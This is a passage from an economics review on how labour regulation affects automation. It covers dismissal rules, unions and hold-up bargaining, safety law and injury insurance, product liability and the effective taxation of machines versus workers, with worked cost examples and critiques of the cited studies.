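One part of the episode does resemble labour regulation. In March 1962 the government sharply raised the wage that farms had to offer Braceros. San's results barely change if the comparison starts in that year, but the programme ended less than three years later, too soon to separate the effect of the wage increase from that of the programme's end.

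### When inventions cross borders

Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 provide evidence that one country's labour policy can affect inventors elsewhere. The reforms made low-skilled labour cheaper, partly by cutting social contributions on low-paid jobs and reducing long-term unemployment benefits. Hémous and colleagues compared non-German companies by how much they relied on the German market. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patenting at a company with a tenth of its market in Germany fell by about a quarter relative to a company with no German market. Other machinery patents did not follow the same pattern.

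A fall of a quarter in automation patents is far more than the wage estimates imply. Low-skilled pay in Germany fell by about 12% relative to high-skilled pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its market in Germany, this lowers the average relative wage across its markets by only 1.2%, and an elasticity of 2.5 then implies about 3% fewer automation patents. The manuscript treats the two results as consistent, but its prediction of a 31% fall applies to a company that sells only in Germany. The reforms may have mattered in ways other than through wages, for example by making workers easier to find. The financial crisis may also have affected companies with German customers differently. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, and the effect faded after 2010.

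Large markets should have the most influence on which machines inventors develop. The United States has an average weight of 21% among the companies in the study, and France has 9%. If low-skilled labour became 10% more expensive in one of these countries alone, the published range would imply roughly 4% to 10% more automation patents for the United States and 2% to 5% more for France. The same increase in a small country would hardly affect which machines are available, but employers there could still buy machines invented for the American market.

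Comparisons between neighbouring firms, such as the border study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, miss this effect. Suppose a minimum wage rise in one state increases robot adoption there by 8%, and also leads a manufacturer to design a cheaper robot that increases adoption by another 3% in both states. Adoption is then up by 11% in the first state and 3% in the second, so the comparison gives 8% and leaves out the increase that the new design caused in both. San compared crops instead of places partly for this reason, since growers anywhere can use a new harvester.

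How far an invention spreads still depends on local wages. A robot designed to replace American workers may be too expensive for a factory in a country where workers cost a tenth as much. It could spread there later if its price fell or local wages rose, perhaps long after the rise in labour costs that led to its invention.

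## Dismissal rules and unions

Minimum wages and payroll taxes cost an employer money for as long as a job lasts, whereas employment protection (legal rules that make dismissal slower or costlier) does so mainly when the job ends, including when a machine replaces the worker. Employment protection can therefore push firms toward automation or away from it. Unions can also have either effect, since the same union may make labour more expensive and refuse to accept new machines.

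### Vacancies and long-serving workers

Dismissal rules can encourage or discourage automation, depending partly on whether someone already has the job. If the job is vacant, an expected dismissal cost of $500 a year for a new hire raises the break-even price of a machine by about $2,200.

Now suppose someone has held the job for twenty years. Dismissing her would cost $30,000, but if the firm keeps her, the chance of having to dismiss her later is only 2% a year. The expected dismissal cost of keeping her is therefore $600 a year, while paying $30,000 now costs $2,400 a year in interest at 8%. The difference of $1,800 a year lowers the break-even price by about $7,800.

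The firm could also wait until she retires and then buy the machine without paying her anything. Dismissal rules should therefore delay automation most in firms that people rarely leave. The Norwegian firms that faced higher payroll taxes shrank mainly by hiring less, which dismissal rules don't prevent.

Strict dismissal rules also take away one of labour's advantages over machines. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) describes a model by Fornino and Manera in which firms can hire and dismiss people faster and more cheaply than they can buy and sell robots. A firm with uneven demand therefore keeps some workers even if robots can do everything they do. If the law makes dismissal difficult, the firm loses this reason to keep them. But a firm that cannot cut its wage bill in a bad year takes a bigger risk whenever it invests, so it may buy fewer machines of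 every kind.

TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, argues for job security in its brief *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026) on the grounds that high turnover may hinder technologies that rely on experience. TUAC is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, because someone who expects to stay has more reason to learn how to run a new machine. The argument applies only to machines that need people to run them.

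### Bargaining over what a machine earns

Once a firm has installed expensive equipment, workers can threaten to leave it idle. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, sets it out in a model where the firm pays for its equipment first and bargains over wages afterwards:

**wage = *β* × [revenue − (1 − *σ*) × cost of equipment]**

Here *β* is workers' bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and *σ* is the fraction of the equipment's cost that the firm loses if production stops. Suppose one worker and a piece of equipment bring in $100,000 a year, and the equipment costs $40,000 a year.

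| | Wage | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bargaining power (*β* = 0.3), cost fully recoverable | $18,000 | $42,000 |
| Weak bargaining power (*β* = 0.3), cost fully lost | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Strong bargaining power (*β* = 0.7), cost fully recoverable | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| Strong bargaining power (*β* = 0.7), cost fully lost | $70,000 | −$10,000 |

In the last case the firm would not buy the equipment, although it would have produced $60,000 more than it cost. Workers might gain by promising to ask for less, but they would have a strong incentive to break that promise once the firm had bought the equipment.

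If a robot does a whole job, the firm has no worker to bargain with over it. Presidente's model therefore predicts that when workers have more bargaining power, firms buy less of the equipment that needs people and more of the equipment that replaces them. One objection is that a robot is also an expensive investment, and the technicians who maintain it can strike. Presidente replies that firms can reprogram robots, resell them or rent them. That is fair for a standard robot arm, but reselling it doesn't recover the months a firm spent rearranging its factory around it.

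### Court rulings in America and reforms in Europe

American employers could traditionally dismiss people without notice or a reason. From the 1970s, state courts made exceptions. The most far-reaching was the good-faith exception, which bars dismissal for a "bad cause". A 1980 California ruling seemed to require a good reason for every dismissal until the state's supreme court narrowed it in 1988. The timing of these rulings depended on which cases happened to reach which judges, so it probably had little to do with firms' plans to automate.

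*Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in states that adopted these exceptions with plants elsewhere. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, investment in machinery and buildings rose by about 7%, and total factor productivity fell by roughly 1.4% to 2.3%. These results are consistent with firms buying more equipment while keeping workers they would rather have dismissed.

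The evidence that machines replaced people is weaker. Autor and colleagues estimated between a 2% fall and a 6% rise in capital per worker, depending on the controls. Employment at the plants also grew by an implausible amount after the rulings, probably because California and Arizona were booming for other reasons. The rise in investment may partly be a recovery from an earlier slump. The findings seem, as Autor and colleagues put it, "suggestive but inconclusive".

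Two other exceptions had no clear effect on investment. One applied when an employer had implied that it would not dismiss people without good cause. Firms could avoid this rule by editing their staff handbooks, so it gave them little reason to buy machines. In a survey from the early 1980s, 63% of large employers had recently removed or changed any wording that might suggest such a promise.

Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019), in *Shielding Firm Value*, tested whether the same rulings led firms to invent cheaper production methods. They used 44,898 yearly observations of listed American firms from 1975 to 1997, and identified process claims in each patent by their wording, since these usually begin with a phrase such as "A method for". In states that adopted the good-faith exception, firms' process inventions rose by 8.9% relative to firms elsewhere, or by 6.1% when the researchers weighted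 patents by citations. Other inventions did not clearly increase.

The increase was larger in industries where labour made up a larger share of costs, which suggests that firms were trying to save on labour. It was no smaller at firms whose lead inventors mostly worked in other states, where the ruling did not protect them, which is evidence against the explanation that inventors worked harder because their own jobs were safer.

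Process inventions include much besides automation. One of Bena and colleagues' examples, a Ford patent, covers a way of joining a steel wheel rim to an aluminium or magnesium centre, which has no obvious connection to replacing workers. So the 8.9% shows that firms looked for cheaper methods, and an unknown part of that was automation.

Several European countries made it easier to hire people on temporary contracts. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied 18 countries between 2000 and 2016 and compared five that eased these rules sharply with others that did not. Among manufacturers that innovated, the share that changed only their production methods fell by ten percentage points, or about 35%, and the share introducing new products rose by ten points.

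These figures come from a survey of what firms had introduced, whether or not they invented it, so they measure adoption more closely than patents do. Firms that considered lower labour costs an important goal were more likely to have changed their production methods. However, process innovation also includes new delivery methods and software. Only five countries reformed, so an unusual decade in one of them could shift the average a good deal.

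### Why comparisons across countries disagree

Traverso and colleagues found that the number of robots grew less where dismissal rules were stricter. They studied 109 country-industry pairs across 18 European countries and the United States, and measured the increase in robots between 2006 and 2016 relative to employment in 2006. Their tables give robots "per worker", but the averages of 6.7 and 12.7 only make sense per thousand workers.

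One study scored each country's dismissal law from 0 to 1. A score 0.16 higher, a typical difference between countries, was associated with 2.7 to 4.4 fewer additional robots per thousand workers in an industry with median capital intensity. This is a large gap, since the average increase was about six. Limits on whether a firm may dismiss someone accounted for the pattern, while rules about procedure had no clear relationship with the increase in robots.

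The gap was smaller in industries with a lot of capital. At the 90th percentile, where the capital stock was worth about a year and a half of sales, the estimated gap could easily be due to chance. Traverso and colleagues think workers in these industries can do more damage by stopping production, which gives firms an extra reason to replace them. But on their estimates, stricter rules would be associated with more robots only where capital exceeded two to three years of sales, and few industries have that much.

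In the main version of their analysis, the negative effect of dismissal rules and the extra effect in capital-intensive industries grew by similar proportions after 2011, because robot adoption sped up, which makes every estimate bigger. This weakens their suggestion that the larger extra effect may reflect a balance shifting toward robots as the technology improves.

Presidente seems to find the opposite. In data on 35 OECD economies and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015, countries with stronger labour rights or employee representation installed more robots in industries where firms could recover little of their investment, such as car making. Where investment was one standard deviation harder to recover than average, they installed 0.2 to 0.4 more robots a year per thousand employees, compared with an overall average of about 0.5. Total investment per worker in these industries was about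 a quarter lower, as the hold-up model predicts.

The two studies examined different laws. Traverso and colleagues' main results concern dismissal law, which affects the cost of replacing a worker. Presidente studied rights to organise, bargain and strike, which affect how much of a firm's earnings workers can claim but do not directly make them harder to dismiss. His main method compares industries within each country, so it cannot show whether countries with stronger rights have more robots overall. Both studies found that worker-friendly law encourages robot use more, or discourages it less, where a firm has a lot of capital to lose.

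Neither study is strong evidence of causation. Dismissal laws barely changed within countries during the decade that Traverso and colleagues studied, so they were mainly comparing 19 legal systems, which differ in many other ways. The tasks that machines can profitably do also vary between countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge which tasks firms could feasibly automate in 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks were automatable under American conditions but not local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. This should be a smaller problem, though still a problem, for samples of mostly rich countries.

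### What unions and works councils do

A union can raise wages, which gives the employer more reason to buy machines. It can also block a machine, or accept it in return for retraining, job guarantees or a share of the savings. Sometimes workers want the machine because it takes over heavy physical work. A works council, a body of elected employees that the employer must inform or consult, usually has less power over pay than a union but may have a say in how work changes.

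The evidence on unions is also mixed. Traverso and colleagues cite a study in which more unionised workforces had more robots, but Presidente found no clear relationship between union membership and robots in industries with a lot to lose. He also found that robots spread faster after 1995 in countries and industries where strikes had been more common. Membership may be a poor measure of union power. In France, for example, union agreements often cover people who never joined.

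European workplaces with employee representation seem to automate more, according to a study by Belloc, Burdin and Landini. As Traverso and colleagues describe it, their explanation is that representatives help bring in technology that requires new skills and redesigned jobs. Such technology would mostly complement workers. But workplaces with representatives may also differ from others in size or management, and a comparison of existing workplaces cannot rule out that these differences explain the pattern.

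Union representation may also affect what happens to workers after firms install robots. Presidente cites a German study in which robots displaced fewer workers in areas with more union members. In such places, a firm may move workers to other jobs and let its workforce shrink through retirement, so much of the union's effect would not show up in a count of robots.

Firms that automate mainly to weaken a union may get little else from it. According to Traverso and colleagues, General Motors and Fiat invested heavily in automation in the 1980s, partly to reduce the control of shop stewards (the union's representatives on the factory floor), and ended up automating too much. A machine bought to strengthen a firm's bargaining position can raise profits while hardly raising output, which makes it a likely source of so-so automation.

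### The East Coast ports

Dockworkers have unusual power because a strike leaves ships and cranes idle at great expense. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers on America's East and Gulf Coasts agreed a six-year contract that runs until September 2030. It raises wages by about 62%, keeps a ban on full automation, and allows some partly automated equipment with job guarantees.

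The wage rise alone would make machines much more attractive. If the worker in the break-even example cost 62% more, the limit would rise from $168,600 to about $273,000. But if a firm had to keep or add a worker for each machine, the machine would save no wages. It would be worth buying only if it moved more containers, used less land or caused fewer accidents.

By raising wages, the contract increases what employers could save by automating, but it also prevents them from realising most of those savings. The restriction lasts only as long as the union can renew it, whereas the higher wages will probably be the starting point for the next contract. Employers therefore have a reason to plan for automation after 2030 even if they install little before then. Shipping companies can also send some cargo through other ports, though importers near New York have limited alternatives.

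### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

In January 2026 Hyundai presented a factory version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It planned to start using the robot at its car plant in the American state of Georgia in 2028. Its South Korean union responded that no such robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between the union and management.

Korea's Yellow Envelope Law strengthened the union's position in March 2026. It allowed workers to strike over business decisions that affect working conditions, and limited the damages that employers can claim from strikers. It also made it easier for subcontracted workers to bargain with the company that controls their work. Lawyers can still argue about whether a plan to buy robots affects working conditions if no one has lost a job yet.

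In the hold-up model, this amounts to a higher *β*. It makes the union better able to stop the robots, but it also gives Hyundai more reason to want them. South Korea has also encouraged automation with tax credits. Hyundai can instead expand production in Georgia, where the Korean union has no say, an option the ports mostly lack. A veto in one country may therefore affect where robots are installed more than how many are installed. For the Korean workers, an agreement that protects existing jobs and lets robots fill vacancies might be safer than a ban.

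### Which firms automate, and when

Dismissal rules seem to encourage automation mainly in firms that can redesign how they work. Bena and colleagues found that, after the good-faith rulings, a firm with about 26 patents cut employment by roughly 7% to 8% more than a firm with four or five, and raised capital per worker by about 7% more. The firm with four or five patents showed no statistically significant change in either.

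Weaker firms may even fall behind. *Penalizing Underdogs* finds that after the same kind of state court rulings, firms trailing their competitors produced fewer and less influential patents because they found it harder to reorganise their staff. Bena and colleagues cite a study in which the rulings reduced investment at the average firm. Autor and colleagues found an increase, but their sample consisted of established manufacturing plants, which are better placed to invest than most businesses.

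The timing is less certain. The effects Autor and colleagues found peaked about three years after a ruling and then faded, perhaps because employers at first overestimated how much the courts would restrict them. The increase in process inventions became clear only after four years and then persisted. A firm can buy an existing machine quickly, but a new production method takes time to develop and may remain useful after employers stop worrying about the rulings.

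In most firms, strict dismissal rules probably slow the replacement of current staff by machines for several years, and may reduce investment overall. The rules are more likely to increase automation over a longer period, as people retire and firms can leave their jobs unfilled. This effect should be strongest in large, inventive firms with a lot of capital at risk. A union can hold automation back even in those firms, but only while its agreement lasts and the employer cannot easily move the work elsewhere.

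## Safety rules, injury insurance and liability

Payroll tax rates are much the same for a clerk and a roofer, but the risk of injury costs the roofer's employer far more. Employers spend money on complying with safety rules and on insurance, and they risk fines, lawsuits or prosecution after an accident. These costs and risks should make machines more attractive for dangerous work, though hardly any studies test this directly. Machines can also injure people, and their owners can then be sued or prosecuted.

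### How injury risk raises labour costs

Compliance spending encourages automation only if it falls when the firm employs fewer people. Spending on training and protective clothing does fall, but many other compliance costs do not. *Mine Safety Law (Revised Draft for Comment)* (NPC Observer, 2026), a draft Chinese law, would require underground mines to have systems for tracking workers, supplying emergency air and providing refuge. A mine would still need all these systems after replacing half its miners, but might not need them if nobody worked underground. Such costs give a firm little reason to automate one job but a strong reason to automate all of them, if the technology allows it.

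Injury insurance is more closely tied to each worker. American insurers charge a percentage of pay that depends on the occupation, then adjust it for the firm's past claims. The table shows the worker paid $35,360 in the break-even example, with 7.65% payroll tax added and assumed round premium rates for a safe job and a dangerous one. Actual rates vary by state and insurer.

| | Clerk | Roofer |
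|---|---|---|
| Assumed premium rate | 0.2% of pay | 15% of pay |
| Premium per year | $71 | $5,304 |
| Full labour cost | $38,140 | $43,370 |
| Break-even price of a machine | $165,800 | $188,600 |
| Rise in that price if past claims add 20% to the premium | $60 | $4,600 |

At these rates, insurance makes up 12% of the roofer's full labour cost and almost none of the clerk's. But roofers work outdoors on buildings that are all different, which is hard for a machine, so the incentive to automate may be strongest where the fewest suitable machines are available. A firm can also lower its premium by preventing falls, and a harness is much cheaper than a robot. Insurers usually adjust small firms' premiums little or not at all, though, because a few years of claims are weak evidence of a small firm's risk. Lower wages may also offset part of the premium, since the insurance pays benefits to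 the firm's own workers.

Prosecution is the hardest cost to estimate. South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), available in English from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, punishes companies and their managers when their neglect of safety duties kills or seriously harms people. A responsible manager faces a year or more in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Full Enforcement on the 27th for Workplaces with Fewer Than 50 Employees*. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won and can be liable for damages of up to five times the loss, according to Asia Economy's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement*.

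Suppose one worker in 10,000 dies each year in a dangerous industry, and every death leads to the maximum company fine. The expected fine is then 500,000 won per worker per year, only a few hundred dollars, which alone would rarely justify a robot. But executives cannot insure themselves against prison, so they may give the risk far more weight than the expected fine alone would warrant. Financial News reported in 2025 that a fatal fire in Busan had led to only the third case of executives being arrested under the Act.

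### What employers did when accidents became costlier

Almost no studies have directly tested how safety law or injury insurance affects automation by counting the machines firms bought after a change in the rules. There seem to be none on American workers' compensation, even though states have reformed their systems many times. The closest studies measure jobs or productivity.

A reform in Argentina required injured workers to go through a government medical commission before they could take further legal action. *Workplace Litigiousness and Labor Market Outcomes*, by Lauletta and Vergara, compares provinces that adopted the reform at different times. Lawsuits fell substantially, and employment was more than 5% higher a year later. Reported accidents did not change, so the reform seems to have made workers cheaper to employ without making work safer. Firms hired more people, as theory predicts,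 but this does not show whether they also bought fewer machines.

American coal mines provide evidence of the opposite kind. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* treats a disaster near a mine as raising the mine's expected cost of future accidents. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%, with some evidence that mines employed more managers. Replacing miners with machines should have raised productivity, so the mines probably worked more slowly and supervised more closely instead. But two years is a short time to re-equip a mine, so this doesn't rule out later mechanisation.

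An older study, *Safety regulation and firm size*, found that the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 contributed to a decline in productivity and forced some small mines to close. Closures complicate any test of whether safety rules lead firms to automate, because if the small mines used less machinery than the large ones, their closure made the average mine more mechanised even if no mine bought new machinery.

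South Korea's law took effect in January 2022. The Hustle's *The robot workforce is coming* cites a report by the news site Rest of World that the law had unintentionally pushed companies toward automation. The same report names a 5% rise in the minimum wage as another cause, so the law's separate effect is unclear. The labour ministry urged companies to focus on managing safety rather than buying robots to replace people, according to Science Times (2022).

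Korean companies spent more on safety. Choi's *70% of Budgets Increased for Serious Accident Prevention Law* reports an employers' federation survey of 367 companies with at least 50 employees, in which more than 70% had raised their safety budgets and about a quarter had at least doubled them. The federation has an interest in showing that the law is expensive, and safety budgets can pay for inspectors and guard rails as well as robots. The law may even have discouraged some investment. Asia Economy's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* describes a study in which the law seemed to reduce companies' long-term environmental and social investment by raising their short-term costs. Such investment is quite different from factory equipment, but a firm short of money after meeting new safety rules could well postpone buying a robot too.

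Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the law until January 2024, so a better test would compare robot purchases by firms just above and just below that size in the two years before the exemption ended. Researchers would have to account for firms that stayed small to avoid the law. Even a good study might find little effect, because nearly half of the 589 people who died in work accidents in South Korea in 2024 were in construction, according to Construction Briefing, and few building sites use robots.

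### Mines that must automate

In China the link between safety policy and automation is much more obvious, because the government directly calls for automation. In 2015 the head of work safety said he dreamed of replacing most coal miners with robots to reduce deaths (Chen, 2015, *China's work safety boss dreams of 'robots' replacing miners*). The National Mine Safety Administration's *Guiding Opinions on Intelligent Mine Construction* (2024), co-signed by six other government bodies, set targets for 2026. Robots or smart equipment were to take over at least 30% of dangerous and heavy posts in coal mines and 20% in other mines, and the number of people underground was to fall by at least 10%.

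The government backs these targets with rewards and penalties. Coal mines that use intelligent equipment earn extra points in safety assessments, according to GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Work Safety has announced incentive policies* (2025). Guidelines on gov.cn call for closing mines that cannot meet safety requirements. The draft law would also make underground work more expensive by requiring a monthly cash allowance for underground miners, and the same article encourages mines to automate to reduce staff.

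Automation has spread quickly under this policy. Xinhua's *Smart mining grows in China to help prevent accidents* (2021) reports that the number of mining machines with smart technology rose from three in 2015 to 494 in 2020. By the end of 2025, China had 1,066 intelligent coal mines, which made up over 65% of its total coal mining capacity, according to GMT8 Press' *Good news came from the intelligent construction of coal mines* (2026).

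Safety policy almost certainly caused some of this, but the figures can't separate its effect from those of falling equipment prices, rising wages or government support for technology. China also closed 5,464 accident-prone coal mines in the five years to 2020, which alone would have raised the automated share of the industry. A mine that installs robots to meet an official target is not responding to the price of labour. The Chinese case therefore shows that a safety regulator can demand automation, but not that ordinary safety costs lead firms to choose it.

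### Injuries after robots arrive

There is far more research on the reverse question, whether robots make work safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) combined data on robots with American injury records from 2005 to 2011, which cover about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in dangerous industries. Where there were 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation), workplaces had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, and manufacturing workplaces had 1.75 fewer.

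These effects are large. If a tenth of an area's workers are in manufacturing, the estimate implies about 1.3 fewer factory injuries a year for each extra robot. The true effect may be smaller, because the period includes the 2008 recession, when factories may have laid off their newest and most accident-prone staff. If areas with many robots were hit harder, those layoffs could explain part of the fall in injuries. However, the result held up in several other checks.

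Gihleb and colleagues followed individuals in Germany over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced reported disability by 5% and the chance of having a physically demanding job by 4%. ITIF (2025) describes a study by De Simone and colleagues of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries, in which having 10% more robots was associated with 2% fewer injuries. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites Italian research that also found fewer accidents, both fatal and non-fatal, especially among men in physically demanding jobs.

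Results from China are less consistent. *Robots as guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced workplace accidents by 0.100 per 1,000 people a year, compared with an average of 0.122. A fall of more than 80% seems too large to take at face value. According to VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians*, existing occupations became safer, and job losses contributed little to the fall in accidents. However, *Robot application and occupational injuries* found that injuries in Guangdong province rose during the first two years after robots were introduced. Stricter local safety regulation reduced or eliminated that rise.

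None of this shows that safety rules cause firms to buy robots. A car factory may buy a welding robot because it is faster, and burns then become rarer even though the safety law has not changed. Strict rules may also make robots safer once they are installed. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports that robots reduced injuries in countries with strong unions and worker protection, such as Finland and Denmark. Such a country could have strict rules, many robots and few injuries even if the rules led no firm to buy a robot.

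The injury studies show that automation can reduce injury costs. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that the robots added between 2005 and 2011 saved $1.69 billion a year in these costs. Even so-so automation can be worthwhile if it prevents injuries. Workers and their families bear part of the cost of injuries, so an employer's own saving is smaller than the total. Employers also have no financial reason to count harm that occurs elsewhere, such as deaths from drugs and alcohol, which injury insurers don't charge them for. In the same American study, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised these deaths by 10.5%, probably because people feared for their jobs.

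### Liability for the machine

Replacing a worker with a machine removes one source of lawsuits but may add another. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, but they can still sue the maker of the machine that injured them. The maker will try to recover the cost by raising prices, so product liability can make automation more expensive for every customer. It can also reduce the number of new machines invented.

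The best evidence comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had much more money. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market, including from implants that had nothing to do with the lawsuits. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared implants with other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy, leaving out the types of implant that had caused the lawsuits. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that implant patents fell 36% relative to patents for other devices. DuPont's own patenting did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

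Congress exempted such suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo think liability could also drive suppliers away from AI and robotics, where small start-ups often depend on large suppliers. If a start-up's warehouse robot injures someone and the start-up cannot pay, lawyers will look for a richer company to sue, perhaps the one that supplied the chips or the AI model. That company may decide that sales to robot makers are not worth the risk.

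Liability makes risky products less profitable, but it also creates demand for safer ones, so it does not always reduce invention. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that medical device patents fell after American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. They also found, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, that lawsuits reduced new products in the affected device categories but did not slow firms' patenting, and seemed to lead to safer devices. The implant case was unusual because the suppliers could leave the market, whereas a company that makes only robots has more reason to improve them.

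### Who pays for which mistake

How liability affects an employer depends on who pays for a worker's errors and who pays for a machine's. If a delivery van's driver has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $300,000, the expected cost is $3,000 a year. A self-driving van that causes half as many such accidents has an expected cost of $1,500 a year.

| Who pays for the driver's error | Who pays for the machine's error | Yearly advantage to the machine |
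|---|---|---|
| The firm | The firm | $1,500 |
| The firm | The maker, which charges the firm $1,500 more a year | $1,500 |
| The firm | The maker, which does not raise its price | $3,000 |
| The driver, as an independent contractor | The firm | −$1,500 |

In the first two cases, the machine's advantage equals the harm it prevents, and this advantage raises the break-even price by about $6,500. In the third case, the firm would have a reason to choose the machine even if it crashed more often than the driver. In the last case, the firm has a reason to keep the driver even though the machine is twice as safe.

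The size of the damages also matters. A driver's mistake usually affects one van, while a software fault can affect a whole fleet, and a court may award more if it finds the company knew of the fault. If the average machine accident cost $900,000, the machine's expected accident cost would be $4,500 a year. A firm that paid for both kinds of error would then expect to pay $1,500 a year less for accidents with the driver, even though the driver would have twice as many.

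Current laws divide these costs in different ways. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This is close to the second case if manufacturers and insurers pass their costs on. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

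Safety rules and injury insurance do little for an employer whose AI system makes an expensive mistake without injuring anyone, such as giving a customer the wrong price. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect advice from its website's chatbot, much as it would have been for an employee's advice. The employer might recover the loss from the AI supplier, but suppliers' contracts often limit their liability. Where one mistake could be very costly, the firm may keep someone to check the AI's work, and that person's pay reduces the saving from automation.

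## How machines are taxed, and what happened when that changed

Minimum wages, payroll taxes, dismissal rules and injury costs make workers more expensive. Governments also influence automation through taxes on the income machines generate. The United States has cut these taxes several times since 2002, and South Korea raised them slightly in 2018. American factories that got the largest tax breaks bought more machinery, as theory predicts, but they also hired more people. This counts against the view that light taxes on machines mainly destroy jobs.

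### The effective tax on a machine and on a worker

An effective tax rate combines all the taxes that come between what a machine or a worker earns for the firm and what the investor or worker keeps. In the published version of their Brookings paper, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo define it for capital as:

**effective tax on capital = 1 − (investor's return after tax / machine's return before tax)**

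A machine's return is what it earns in a year minus the value it loses. Suppose a $1,000 machine loses $150 of its value each year, and investors want $40 a year after tax. Without taxes, the machine would have to earn $190. If taxes raise that to $194.44, the machine's return is $44.44. Of that, $4.44 goes to tax, so the effective tax rate is 10%.

To find out how much a machine has to earn, the three economists use the user cost formula and add the taxes that owners and lenders pay on their income. They use the average tax that corporations actually paid on profits, 17.5% in 2018, because many pay less than the legal rate of 21%. The result depends heavily on who owns the machine and how they paid for it. With full expensing, the paper's formulas and approximate tax rates give:

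| Owner and source of money | Effective tax on a machine |
|---|---|
| Corporation, shareholders' money | about 15% |
| Corporation, borrowed money | about −1% |
| Partnership, partners' own money | 0% |
| Partnership, borrowed money | about 10% |

The second rate is negative because the corporation saves 17.5% in tax on the interest it pays, while its lenders pay an average of only 16.8% in tax on that interest. The average rate for equipment and software, weighted by investment, fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Faster deductions account for about half of the fall.

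For labour, the calculation adds the 15.3% payroll tax to an income tax of about 10%, the average for people outside the top 5% of earners. The paper also treats 35 cents of each dollar of employer benefits, such as health insurance, as a tax, because earlier research suggests that workers value that dollar at only 65 cents. The total is 25.5%. People who take a job may also lose welfare payments, and including that loss raises the rate to 33.5%. The widely quoted figure of 28.5% comes from a March 2020 conference draft, which Brookings summarised at the time.

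These rates can give a misleading picture of how much taxes affect a firm's choice. In the example, cutting the effective tax from 20% to 5% lowers what the machine has to earn from $200 to about $192, or 4%. Taxing the machine at 25.5%, the same rate as labour, would raise that amount to about $204, only 7% more than without tax. A 25.5% tax on labour, however, means that an employer pays $134 for every $100 the worker keeps. Equal rates would still add far more to the cost of the worker, because most of a machine's earnings only replace its lost value, and the effective rate leaves those earnings out.

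### Simulated tax reforms

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo then calculated which tax rates would make people best off while raising the same revenue. For capital, the best rate *t* satisfies:

***t* / (1 − *t*) = *m* / *ε***

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the supply of capital rises when investors keep 1% more of their return, and *m* reflects how badly the government needs revenue. The best tax is lower when people cut their saving more in response to higher taxes. The paper sets *ε* at 0.65, and its results imply an *m* of about 0.236, which gives a capital tax of 26.65%.

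The formula for labour is the same except for one adjustment. People who lose their jobs typically suffer a lasting fall in earnings of around 15%. The paper takes this as evidence that too few people would be in work even without taxes, and lowers the labour tax to compensate. With a supply response of 0.7, the best rate is 18.22%. Without the adjustment, and with *m* unchanged, it would be about 25%, almost exactly the actual rate, so the argument for a lower labour tax depends mostly on the 15% estimate.

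The simulations start from a 25.5% tax on labour and a 10% tax on capital, the rates of the 2010s. Some include an automation tax, which in the model applies only to machines in tasks where people still have an advantage:

| Reform | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Best rates: labour 18.22%, capital 26.65% | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
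| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |
| Automation tax of 13.07%, labour tax cut to 24.89% | +1.96% | +2.54 points |

The limited reforms raise the labour share more than the best tax rates do. All four policies return a similar number of tasks to people, but the best rates also make capital more expensive in the tasks that remain automated. Firms cannot easily use less capital in those tasks, so capital's share of income is larger.

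In the model, cutting taxes on machines also appears to be an expensive way to create jobs. The cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised simulated employment by 1.01%, at about $163,000 per job. A labour tax cut with the same total cost would have raised it by 3.56%, at about $46,000 per job.

These figures are sensitive to the details of the model. In the conference draft, which had the same authors and basic argument, the best labour tax was 9% instead of 18.22%, and employment rose by 6.5%. The published employment gain is more than a third smaller.

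### Objections to the calculation

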